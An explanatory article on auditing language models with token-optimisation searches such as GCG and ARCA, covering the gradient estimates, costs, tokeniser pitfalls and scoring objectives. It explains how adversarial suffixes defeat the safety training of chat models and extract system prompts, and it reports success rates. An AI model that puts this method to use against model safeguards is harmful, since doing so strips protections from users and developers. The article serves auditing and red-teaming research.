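# Auditing language models by searching for prompts with a token optimiser

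## What does it mean to audit a language model with a token optimiser?

Auditing a language model with a token optimiser means using a search algorithm to find inputs that make the model behave in some unwanted way. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary prompt, changes it one token (a small unit of text) at a time, and keeps the changes that improve a numerical score. The score is a proxy for the behaviour that worries the auditor, such as a toxic reply to an innocent question or the disclosure of confidential instructions. A developer or an outside evaluator can run this search before release to learn what a model might do. Much of the literature treats the same algorithms as methods of attack, because they became famous in 2023 for defeating the safety training of commercial chatbots.

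The word "audit" usually covers more than a token search. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any structured evaluation that aims to identify risks and improve transparency by checking a system against stated requirements. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) uses it more narrowly, for finding pairs of prompt and output that satisfy a given criterion. A token search is an audit only in this narrower sense. How much its results contribute to an audit in the broader sense depends on what the auditor claims from them.

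### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. If the model outputs "all", that word joins the context and the model computes new probabilities, this time giving "the" 0.77. The model generates text by repeating this step. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. In most chat products, the software silently places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's prompt (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

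Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has one fixed output; in the example it gives "all the". Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same fragment would continue with "the" about a third of the time. With greedy decoding, an auditor can report whether a prompt produces an output, but with sampling the auditor has to decide how often the prompt must produce it to count. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, require the probability of a toxic output to exceed some threshold, but avoid the issue in their own experiments by making the models deterministic.

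To get the probability of a whole output, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens: 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, for "all the". Long outputs make such products minute, so programs add logarithms instead. For an output *o* of *n* tokens after a prompt *x*,

$$\log p(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}).$$

For "all the" the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, where zero would mean certainty. This log-probability is useful to a search because it can rise by small amounts while the output is still far from appearing. Jones and colleagues point out that an output with a probability of at least one half is guaranteed to be the one greedy decoding produces. Greedy decoding can also produce a less probable output, such as "all the" at 0.34.

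These probabilities all depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model. A gradient measures how much a result would change if each number that went into it moved slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A token optimiser keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of whether swapping it into the prompt would improve the score. The estimate is rough because tokens are discrete, so a swap changes the input by more than the slight movement a gradient describes. The algorithm therefore runs the model on the most promising swaps to check them. It needs a guide like this because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of ten tokens, which is far too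 many to try.

Gradients require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activations. With query-only access, which the literature calls black-box, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. There are several levels in between, and the most common gives access to the model's output probabilities. Casper and colleagues tabulate what each level permits. Queries are enough for gradient-free searches and for testing prompts found by searching on another model. Probability-guided searches need the output probabilities. Gradient-based searches need white-box access, or at least an arrangement that lets the auditor run any computation on the model without copying it.

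Researchers disagree about how much access an audit should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and the results reflect how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, because anomalous failures are hard to find by querying alone. A token search draws on both arguments, since it uses gradients to find a prompt and then an ordinary query to confirm what the prompt does.

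### The same loop with a different objective

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an input crafted to bypass a model's safety training and elicit harmful output. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token optimiser that most later ones build on. GCG leaves the user's harmful request intact and searches for a string of tokens to add after it that maximises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. It doesn't need to optimise for the rest of the reply because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

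Nothing in the search loop depends on that choice of objective. The step from jailbreaking to auditing fits on one line:

$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{L}(x): \quad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{agreement to a harmful request} \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(x) = \text{any score for a behaviour}.$$

The idea is older than GCG, and so is its use for studying models. In August 2019 Wallace, Feng and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), published a gradient-guided search for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction whatever input follows. They remarked that "the only task-specific component is the loss function", and they ran the search on classifiers, question-answering systems and the text generator GPT-2. Three words in front of positive film reviews cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2%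 to 29.1%. (Wallace and colleagues called their sequences triggers, though nobody had planted the behaviour; later work mostly keeps the word for inputs that set off something trained in on purpose.)

That was an attack, but the same paper contains something close to an audit. One of its models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first. For pairs in which the second sentence did follow, adding the word "nobody" to it made the model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues linked such words to known biases in the training data. Because the word was readable and worked across a whole dataset, it supported the general conclusion that the model relied on a verbal cue instead of comparing the sentences. Few later searches have found anything as easy to interpret.

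In March 2023 Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), an optimiser whose stated purpose was auditing. ARCA searches over prompt and output together. The auditor writes a function φ(*x*, *o*) that scores a prompt-output pair, and the algorithm looks for a high-scoring pair in which *o* is the model's greedy output for *x*. One φ rewarded harmless prompts about a celebrity with toxic continuations, and another rewarded French prompts with English continuations. Jones and colleagues thought the method's main advantage was that a new φ is easy to write, because an auditor has many behaviours to check and can't build a separate tool for each.

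Chat models with safety training were harder targets. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that ARCA and a rival optimiser mostly failed against Vicuna, an open chat model, and conjectured that a stronger optimiser would succeed. GCG, which appeared the next month, produced the exact target string on Vicuna in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, its nearest predecessor. The prompts it found also transferred to models that weren't used in the search. Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Because of these results, token optimisers became publicly known as jailbreaking tools.

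In February 2024, *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of objectives again, using GCG to find prompts that make a model reveal its system prompt, include a planted web link or reply without end. More recently, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for the system prompt that made those numbers most probable, an objective that does not describe an unwanted reply. In theory, the best-scoring prompt is the original instruction.

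GCG lowered the average loss from 0.523 with no system prompt to 0.470, compared with 0.410 for the true instruction. But none of the 20 prompts it found named the animal, and they barely changed the model's stated preference. The information was recoverable, since Hu and colleagues identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs with a different method, which has the model put an optimised input into words.

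### What an attacker needs and what an auditor needs

An auditor uses prompts as evidence for a true statement about the model, whereas an attacker only needs one prompt that produces the harmful output. The attacker's prompt can be gibberish, it can work for reasons unrelated to the request, and it can come after thousands of failures. Carlini and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons for studying adversarial inputs. Some researchers want to know how a system fares against real opponents. Others want to know its worst-case behaviour even where no opponent is likely, as one might test a self-driving car under conditions that nobody would bother to arrange. The second aim is closer to an auditor's, but an auditor may also care about the model's typical behaviour.

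After a search, an auditor might claim any of four things:

- an input exists that produces the behaviour;
- the model holds the knowledge or disposition behind the behaviour;
- the behaviour occurs in ordinary use;
- the behaviour is absent.

Each needs different evidence, and finding a prompt shows only that some input produces the behaviour. The auditor runs the prompt on the version of the model that users will get, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) confirms that the output shows the behaviour. One success is enough to show this, however odd the prompt. The judge's verdicts need checking, though. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a listed word, and in one of their hits Vicuna produced an obscenity, immediately followed by a statement that it was joking and an offer of polite help.

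Showing that some prompt produces a behaviour can also be a weak finding. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, under certain assumptions, every behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability can be brought out by some sufficiently long prompt. If that holds for real models, the existence of such a prompt hardly distinguishes one model from another.

An auditor who goes on to claim that the model knows something, or is disposed to do it, could be wrong, as one of Geiping and colleagues' own demonstrations shows. They asked LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta with extensive safety tuning, to repeat a random 19-digit number. It refused, and the probability of the number was 0%. They then used GCG to find a prompt after which the model gave the number with a probability of 100%. This isn't evidence that LLaMA had memorised the number or was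 inclined to produce it, because the experimenters had picked the digits and written them into the objective. If the target had been a paragraph from a private document, the search would have worked in the same way, and an auditor might well have reported a leak.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A single prompt can't show that reliability. As evidence that a behaviour comes from the model itself, an auditor would want it to persist when the prompt is reworded, and to include content that neither the optimiser's objective nor the prompt supplied.

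A claim about ordinary use concerns propensity, which is how often a model shows a behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. Measuring propensity requires counting how often the behaviour occurs in a sample of realistic inputs. The sample has to be described because a single propensity score changes with the mix of situations in the test, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns. A token search does not sample realistic inputs. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) observes that token-level attacks tend to return strings no real user would type, so they are of little interest to developers who want to prevent failures in deployment. It also argues against simply waiting for failures to turn up in testing, because a deployed model handles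 far more conversations than any test can simulate, and its users will therefore meet behaviour that testers never saw.

A claim that a model lacks a behaviour is the hardest to support, because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Jones and colleagues said their method leaves unresolved the task of certifying that a model lacks a failure mode. Carlini and colleagues later measured the problem by running ARCA on test cases where they already knew a working prompt existed, and it failed on nearly nine in ten. They warned against treating failed attacks as proof of safety. Three months later a survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), cited their paper as showing that aligned models "can effectively counter" a wide range of white-box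 attacks, although GCG had by then broken one of the models concerned. An auditor who wants to report that a behaviour is absent has to show at least that the search finds it in models known to have it, and even then the report covers only the kinds of prompt the search could reach.

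## How does the search choose its tokens?

How much a search can find depends on how it chooses which token to change next, because it can't try every prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, prompts of 20 tokens, the length Zou and colleagues used for GCG. A computer that tested a billion prompts a second would get through about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a year.

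Even when a search changes only one token at a time, there are too many possible swaps to test them all. A 20-token prompt has about 640,000 single-token swaps (20 positions, each with 31,999 alternatives). Running the model on every one would find the best swap at each step, but a 500-step search would need about 320 million runs. Most token optimisers therefore use the gradient to choose a few promising swaps to test.

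### Estimating the effect of a swap

Most of these methods share an estimate worked out in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). The paper's targets were classifiers that read text one character at a time, but the same reasoning applies to tokens. The method writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of all embeddings gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding. Unlike a look-up, the multiplication has a gradient (*ADAPT*; Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026). Swapping token *a* for token *b* subtracts 1 in *a*'s place and adds 1 in *b*'s, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient at *b* minus the gradient at *a*.

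The same estimate can be written in terms of embeddings. Let *e<sub>v</sub>* be the embedding of a candidate token *v*, let *e<sub>x<sub>t</sub></sub>* be that of the token now at position *t*, and let *g<sub>t</sub>* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{t \to v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + (e_v - e_{x_t})^{\top} g_t .$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the current token at (0.2, 0.4), a candidate at (1.5, 0.0) and a gradient of (−1.0, 0.5). Swapping in the candidate moves the embedding by (1.3, −0.4), so the estimated change in the loss is 1.3 × (−1.0) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = −1.5. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which computes gradients) give *g<sub>t</sub>* at every position. A matrix multiplication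 then produces all 640,000 estimates.

HotFlip chose its changes using these estimates and a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once instead of only the best one. Tested on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics, it made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic for more than 90% of the stories.

The formula is less reliable for tokens, because it is a first-order Taylor expansion and token embeddings can lie far apart. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) checked how well the estimates predicted the real effects of swaps among the tokens that GCG ranks highest. The agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding a penalty for candidates far from the current token raised this to 0.285. The order of the top-ranked candidates is therefore a poor guide to which swap is best. The study didn't test how well the gradient separates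 those candidates from the rest of the vocabulary.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with this in *AutoPrompt* by using the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. AutoPrompt picks one position, takes the *k* tokens with the best estimates there, runs the model with each and keeps the one with the best actual score. Shin and colleagues designed it to find out what language models know without retraining them. They gave RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, a film review followed by a few searched tokens and a blank. They classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly as positive or negative from the words RoBERTa put in the blank, compared with 85.2% when they wrote the prompt by hand. The searched tokens in the best prompt were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

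### GCG, step by step

GCG keeps AutoPrompt's two stages but changes where the candidates come from. The input has a fixed part (the system prompt and the user's request), then the editable tokens, then the formatting that marks the start of the model's reply. The loss is the negative log-probability of a target string at the start of the reply, though any other differentiable score would also work. The steps below use Zou and colleagues' settings and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

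1. Fill the 20 editable positions with placeholder tokens, such as exclamation marks.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every editable position, and with it an estimate for each of the 640,000 possible swaps.
3. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Draw 512 of them at random, choosing first a position and then a token from its list.
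5. Run the model on all 512 resulting prompts and compute the exact loss of each.
6. Make the swap with the lowest exact loss, and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

A toy example with three candidates shows why the search includes step 5. Suppose the current loss is 4.0, so the model gives the target string a probability of *e*<sup>−4.0</sup>, or 1.8%.

| Swap | Change predicted by the gradient | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
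|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| B | −0.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 7.4% |
| C | −0.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.0% |

A search that relied on the gradient alone would choose swap A, which lowers the probability of the target. GCG scores the shortlisted swaps exactly and chooses B, which quadruples that probability. The gradient was wrong about the best swap, but it was still useful because it put B on the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute and keeps the exact scoring, on the grounds that the prediction can be approximate if the final choice is exact.

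GCG always moves to the best of its 512 candidates, even if all of them are worse than the current prompt. The loss can therefore rise from one round to the next, which may help the search escape a local minimum. The last prompt isn't necessarily the best one, so a careful implementation records the prompt with the lowest loss so far.

In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position before it considers any candidate tokens, so the round is wasted if none of them helps there. GCG instead spreads its candidates over all 20 positions. With the same number of candidates per round, Zou and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases with GCG and 3% with AutoPrompt.

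The search can optimise the same editable tokens for several requests at once. Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on 25 requests, by summing the gradients and losses over all of them. They found it better to start with one request and add the next only when the suffix worked on those already included. The search can also sum over several models, if they split text into tokens in the same way. An auditor can use this method to look for tokens that produce a behaviour in many contexts, which are stronger evidence than tokens that produce it in one.

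The tokens also don't have to come at the end of the request. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tried every insertion point in 50 requests, and a short GCG run never reached its lowest loss with the tokens at the end.

### ARCA: searching over prompt and output together

GCG needs a target string. An auditor who wants to know whether a harmless prompt can lead to a toxic reply may not care which toxic reply it is, and guessing one in advance could mean guessing something the model would never write. ARCA leaves the output open. Jones and colleagues state the problem as

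$$\text{maximise } \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o,$$

where φ is the auditor's score for the pair and *f*(*x*) is the greedy output for *x*. The constraint ensures that the pair is real behaviour and not merely a prompt next to a reply that the auditor would find alarming. But *f* picks the most probable token at each position, and a small change in the input usually leaves that choice as it was, so the constraint provides no gradient to follow. ARCA therefore replaces it with a reward for outputs that the model finds probable:

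$$\text{maximise } \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

The number λ sets how much that reward counts. The new formula relaxes the original constraint, so the pair that scores best might break it. ARCA checks for this during the search and returns a pair only when *f*(*x*) = *o* and φ is above a threshold. Jones and colleagues found that the constraint often held even when the output's probability was well below one half, the level that would guarantee it.

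The algorithm goes through the prompt positions and then the output positions one at a time, looking for the best token at each while holding the others fixed. The gradient estimate for a prompt token works much as it does in AutoPrompt. Output tokens cause a difficulty that doesn't arise in GCG, which keeps the output fixed.

The gradient of log *p*(*o* | *x*) with respect to an output token's embedding doesn't reflect how likely the model was to produce that token. The program gets that probability by computing a table of probabilities for the whole vocabulary from the preceding tokens and looking up the token's entry. The token's own embedding enters the computation only when the model predicts later tokens. The last output token, *o<sub>n</sub>*, has no later tokens, so the gradient with respect to its embedding is exactly zero, even though the choice of *o<sub>n</sub>* affects log *p*(*o*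 | *x*). At earlier output positions the gradient isn't zero, but it reflects only how well the token leads to what follows.

ARCA avoids the problem by splitting the log-probability in two. For a candidate token *v* at output position *i*,

$$\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v, o_{i+1:n} \mid x) = \underbrace{\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)}_{\text{autoregressive term}} + \underbrace{\log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)}_{\text{approximated term}} .$$

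The autoregressive term covers everything up to and including *v*. ARCA can compute it exactly, because a single forward pass gives the probability of every possible *v*. The second term covers the tokens after *v*. Computing it exactly would take a separate pass for each token in the vocabulary, so ARCA uses gradients to estimate both this term and φ.

For example, the prompt might be "So long and thanks for" and the output "all the". To reconsider the first output token, ARCA reads the probabilities of all the candidates from one table, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". But it has to estimate how probable "the" would be as the next word after each candidate. Nothing follows the second output token, so when ARCA reconsiders that one, the table gives the whole log-probability.

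ARCA also computes its gradients in an unusual place. HotFlip and AutoPrompt take the gradient at the token currently in the prompt. ARCA puts *k* randomly chosen tokens *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>k</sub>* in that position one after another, takes the gradient at each and averages the resulting estimates:

$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \Big[ \phi(x, o_{1:i-1}, v_j, o_{i+1:n}) + \lambda \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v_j) \Big].$$

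A constant that is the same for every *v* drops out because only the ranking matters. A gradient taken at one token describes the loss near that token, but the best replacement may be far from it. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging gradients over scattered tokens gives a better and less noisy estimate of the loss across the whole vocabulary. In their experiments they averaged 32 gradients, which the program can compute as a single batch. They then added the autoregressive term, scored the 32 best candidates exactly and kept the best one. They repeated this for at most 50 rounds.

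Jones and colleagues' comparisons with AutoPrompt show what each of the two changes contributes. When both optimisers had to find a harmless prompt and a toxic output together, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did. They attribute this to the autoregressive term. When the output was fixed in advance, that term had no effect on the ranking, so any advantage had to come from the averaging. For three-token toxic outputs from GPT-2, ARCA's average success rate was 58% and AutoPrompt's was 29%, counting only outputs that at least one run produced.

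ARCA still searches one token position at a time, as AutoPrompt does. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that drew candidates from all positions would probably improve on GCG, but they didn't build one.

### Optimisers that don't swap tokens by gradient

Another approach is to give up on discrete tokens for most of the search. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which stores a probability for every token at every position. To run the model on such a mixture, GBDA feeds it a weighted average of embeddings:

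$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j),$$

where (π<sub>*i*</sub>)<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of token *j* at position *i*. The weights can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent applies. A technique called the Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the weights and sharpens them, so that each mixture comes close to a single token drawn at random. A temperature setting controls how close.

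The search must end with real tokens. A blend of two words' embeddings corresponds to no word, and a low loss for the blend doesn't guarantee a low loss for either word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some texts drawn from a successful mixture fail, so they keep drawing until one works or they reach a limit. Against classifiers, this method cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a news-sorting task.

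Wen, Goldblum and colleagues developed PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators (*Hard Prompts Made Easy*, 2023). It stays closer to real tokens. PEZ keeps one freely movable vector for each position. In every round it finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens and applies it to the movable vectors. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes this as a version of projected gradient descent. Earlier methods moved the vectors themselves to the nearest tokens after every round. Wen and colleagues point out that such a search can stall, because a vector returns to the same token whenever its step is too short to reach a new one. In PEZ the short steps accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest one.

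Neither GBDA nor PEZ has done well at making language models produce exact text. In Zou and colleagues' tests, they didn't produce a single target string on Vicuna or Llama-2. The comparison wasn't quite even, because over the 500 steps each method ran, GBDA and PEZ made 8,000 gradient computations (working on 16 prompts at a time), while GCG scored 256,000 candidates. Wen and colleagues had also used more steps, 3,000, in their own image experiments. However, Jones and colleagues gave GBDA 20.4 seconds a run, while ARCA took an average of 11.5 seconds to solve a three-token output, and GBDA's success rate was still only 4%, compared with 58% for ARCA. More computation might narrow the gap, but the difference in computation is unlikely to explain all of it.

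A search can also work without gradients. The simplest version changes a token at random, runs the model and keeps the change if the score improves. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a random attacker like this as their baseline, and HotFlip did far more damage to the classifier. Even a poor gradient estimate helps a lot when good swaps are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 640,000 possible swaps would lower the loss, and that 200 of those make it onto GCG's shortlist of 5,120. A batch of 512 would contain 0.8 good swaps on average if drawn at random from all possible swaps, and 20 if drawn from the shortlist.

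Other gradient-free methods improve on random guessing. Cardoso and colleagues describe BEAST, which builds a prompt from left to right. It keeps a set of partial prompts, samples several possible next tokens for each from the model's predictions, and retains the extensions with the lowest loss. The method is fast because the same forward pass scores a prompt and proposes its next token. An auditor needs only the model's output probabilities to run it. However, BEAST never revises an earlier token.

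Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, combines the two kinds of search. They used it to find prompts that activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as strongly as possible, rather than prompts that produce unwanted replies. In their trials with GCG, the starting prompt strongly influenced whether the search succeeded, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. ADAPT therefore builds several starting prompts by beam search and improves each separately, using both gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It outperformed GCG and BEAST on this task.

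### What a search costs

Almost all of GCG's cost lies in scoring candidates. Each round takes one gradient computation and 512 runs of the model, so 500 rounds take 256,000 runs, and 3,000 rounds at the same batch size would take about 1.5 million. This is for a single prompt and a single target. An auditor with 100 behaviours to check would need 25.6 million runs at the lower figure, and several times as many if each search started from several different prompts. (The 3,000 steps of PEZ are far cheaper, since PEZ has no batch of candidates to score.)

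ARCA uses less compute. For a three-token prompt and a three-token output, it tests 32 candidates at each of six positions over 50 rounds, which takes at most 9,600 exact evaluations, plus about as many gradients. Jones and colleagues report that no run took more than a minute. But they searched for very short texts on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small models without safety training, so these figures don't show that ARCA would need less compute than GCG on the same problem.

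GCG does some unnecessary work. Li and colleagues found that it had already scored about 6% of the prompts it evaluated. They skipped the repeats, penalised distant tokens and drew more often from the top of the shortlist. With these changes, the search needed only 32,000 evaluations. Later optimisers have improved on this further, and the improvements matter most for interpreting failed searches.

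Counting steps or runs can still mislead when the methods work differently. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models' robustness, records the number of runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations separately. It also distinguishes the computation used to find a prompt from that used to sample replies to it. GCG uses nearly all its computation to find the prompt, whereas a method that makes trivial edits and queries the model thousands of times uses most of its computation, by far, for sampling.

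However large the budget, the search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A run that scores 256,000 prompts covers fewer than one in 10<sup>84</sup> of them, all reached by single swaps from one starting point.

### Token sequences that can't be typed

The optimiser works with tokens, but users type text, which a program called a tokeniser splits into tokens before it reaches the model. Some token sequences change when they are converted to text and back. Suppose a vocabulary contains "foot", "ball" and "football", and the search returns "foot" followed by "ball". As text, this is "football", which the tokeniser may well turn into the single token "football". The model then receives a different input, and the loss calculated during the search doesn't apply to it.

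GCG tries to filter out token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce from text. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GCG converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, then discards those that have changed, unless that would discard all of them. In that case, a sequence the tokeniser would never produce can still get through.

The filter can also fail in a subtler way. *AdversariaLLM* points out that earlier implementations checked the searched tokens without the text around them. If the user's request ends in "foot" and the searched tokens begin with "ball", each part passes the check separately, but the two can merge when joined. The toolbox instead converts the whole conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs and 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more unreachable sequences than the older check. The difference affected 94%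 of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were unreachable. Together with other corrections, such as the handling of spaces and end-of-turn tokens, the new code raised GCG's success rate on some models by up to 28% with the same algorithm and model weights.

With white-box access, an auditor can feed tokens directly to the model, bypassing the tokeniser. A prompt that works only this way still shows how the model behaves, but no one could send it through a chat window, so it doesn't support a claim about what users might encounter. The toolbox stores the full token sequence at every step, including the system prompt and formatting, so that others can check exactly what the model received.

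Running prompts of different lengths together in a batch, as programs usually do, also changes many models' replies, even with greedy decoding. With batching, standard code reproduced only 19% of the 256-token replies that Llama 3.1 8B gives to prompts run one at a time, while the toolbox's corrected code reproduced 71%. An auditor confirming a found prompt should therefore submit it as text and by itself.

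## How is a behaviour turned into a score?

A useful objective has two properties that few scores combine. It is high when the model shows the behaviour and low when it doesn't, and it changes a little when a prompt gets slightly closer to producing the behaviour. Without those small changes, the search has no basis for choosing which token swap to keep.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write down the score an auditor would ideally use. A utility function *U* rates every possible reply *y*, and the search looks for the prompt *x* with the highest expected rating:

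$$J(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, U(y).$$

If *U* is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for all others, *J*(*x*) is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. *J*(*x*) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible reply, and there are as many possible replies as prompts of the same length. Baker and colleagues can estimate *J* with little compute for small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they can use one batch of samples for any *U*. Even on these models, their method does better than GCG in some tests and worse in others. For real language models, auditors use substitutes for *J*.

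### Why not simply ask a judge?

The obvious substitute, searching for prompts that improve a judge's verdict on one generated reply, fails for two reasons, according to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They had entered the competition, in which one task was to make a safety-trained Llama-2 misbehave.

One reason is that the verdict has no usable gradient. The judge reads tokens that the model has already picked, and a small change in the prompt usually changes neither those picks nor the verdict. ARCA relaxed its constraint because of the same obstacle. A one-token reply is an exception, because a single run gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and the program can weight each probability by that token's rating. From the second token on, the probabilities depend on the earlier tokens, so the program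 would need a separate run for every possible beginning.

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) gets around the lack of a gradient by having the model pass on a weighted mixture of tokens at each step instead of picking one. It makes the mixtures with the Gumbel-softmax technique that GBDA applies to prompts. A safety classifier takes the mixtures as input, and gradients run back from its output through the model to the prompt. In the basic version, the classifier receives both the prompt and the reply. In a variant, it receives the word "Hi" instead of the prompt, so the prompt can affect its output only through the reply. As with GBDA, a prompt that works with mixtures may fail when the model has to choose real tokens.

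The other reason applies even to a search that uses no gradients. Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and a swap raises that to 1 in 1,000. Under greedy decoding the model refuses in both cases and the judge fails both, so the score gives no basis for keeping a swap that made a harmful reply a hundred times more likely. If all 512 candidates in a round of GCG fail, the choice among them is arbitrary. The swap does raise the log-probability of a harmful reply, by 4.6, which is why most objectives use the log-probability of some particular text.

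### Forcing a chosen string

Token forcing replaces the whole set of unwanted replies with one target string *t*, often just the opening of a reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Every target token is known in advance, so the program can compute the loss in a single run of the model without generating anything. This suits an auditor looking for an exact text, such as a dangerous terminal command that somebody may have trained a model to produce. For a broader behaviour, the auditor has to guess a string that the behaviour would start with.

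Even for an exact text the plain sum has a weakness. One wrong token spoils the string, but the sum allows several very probable tokens to make up for one improbable token. Straznickas and colleagues replaced the sum with mellowmax, an operator defined in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Writing ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> for the loss on token *i*, which is −log of its probability,

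$$\text{mm}_\omega(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right).$$

When ω is close to zero this is nearly the average loss. When ω is large it is nearly the largest loss, which belongs to the least likely token. Here is a comparison for a target of four tokens, with ω = 1 and lower scores better:

| Prompt | Probabilities of the four target tokens | Plain sum | Mellowmax |
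|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.04 | 3.53 | 1.96 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.67 | 0.92 |

The plain sum ranks A above B. Yet A will almost certainly fail under greedy decoding, because the model gives one target token a probability of only 4% and is bound to have a likelier choice. In B, every target token could already be the model's first choice, and mellowmax ranks B above A by a wide margin. Mellowmax also directs the search to the token that most needs to improve. At prompt A, the fourth token accounts for 88% of the weight in the mellowmax gradient, whereas the plain sum weights all four losses equally.

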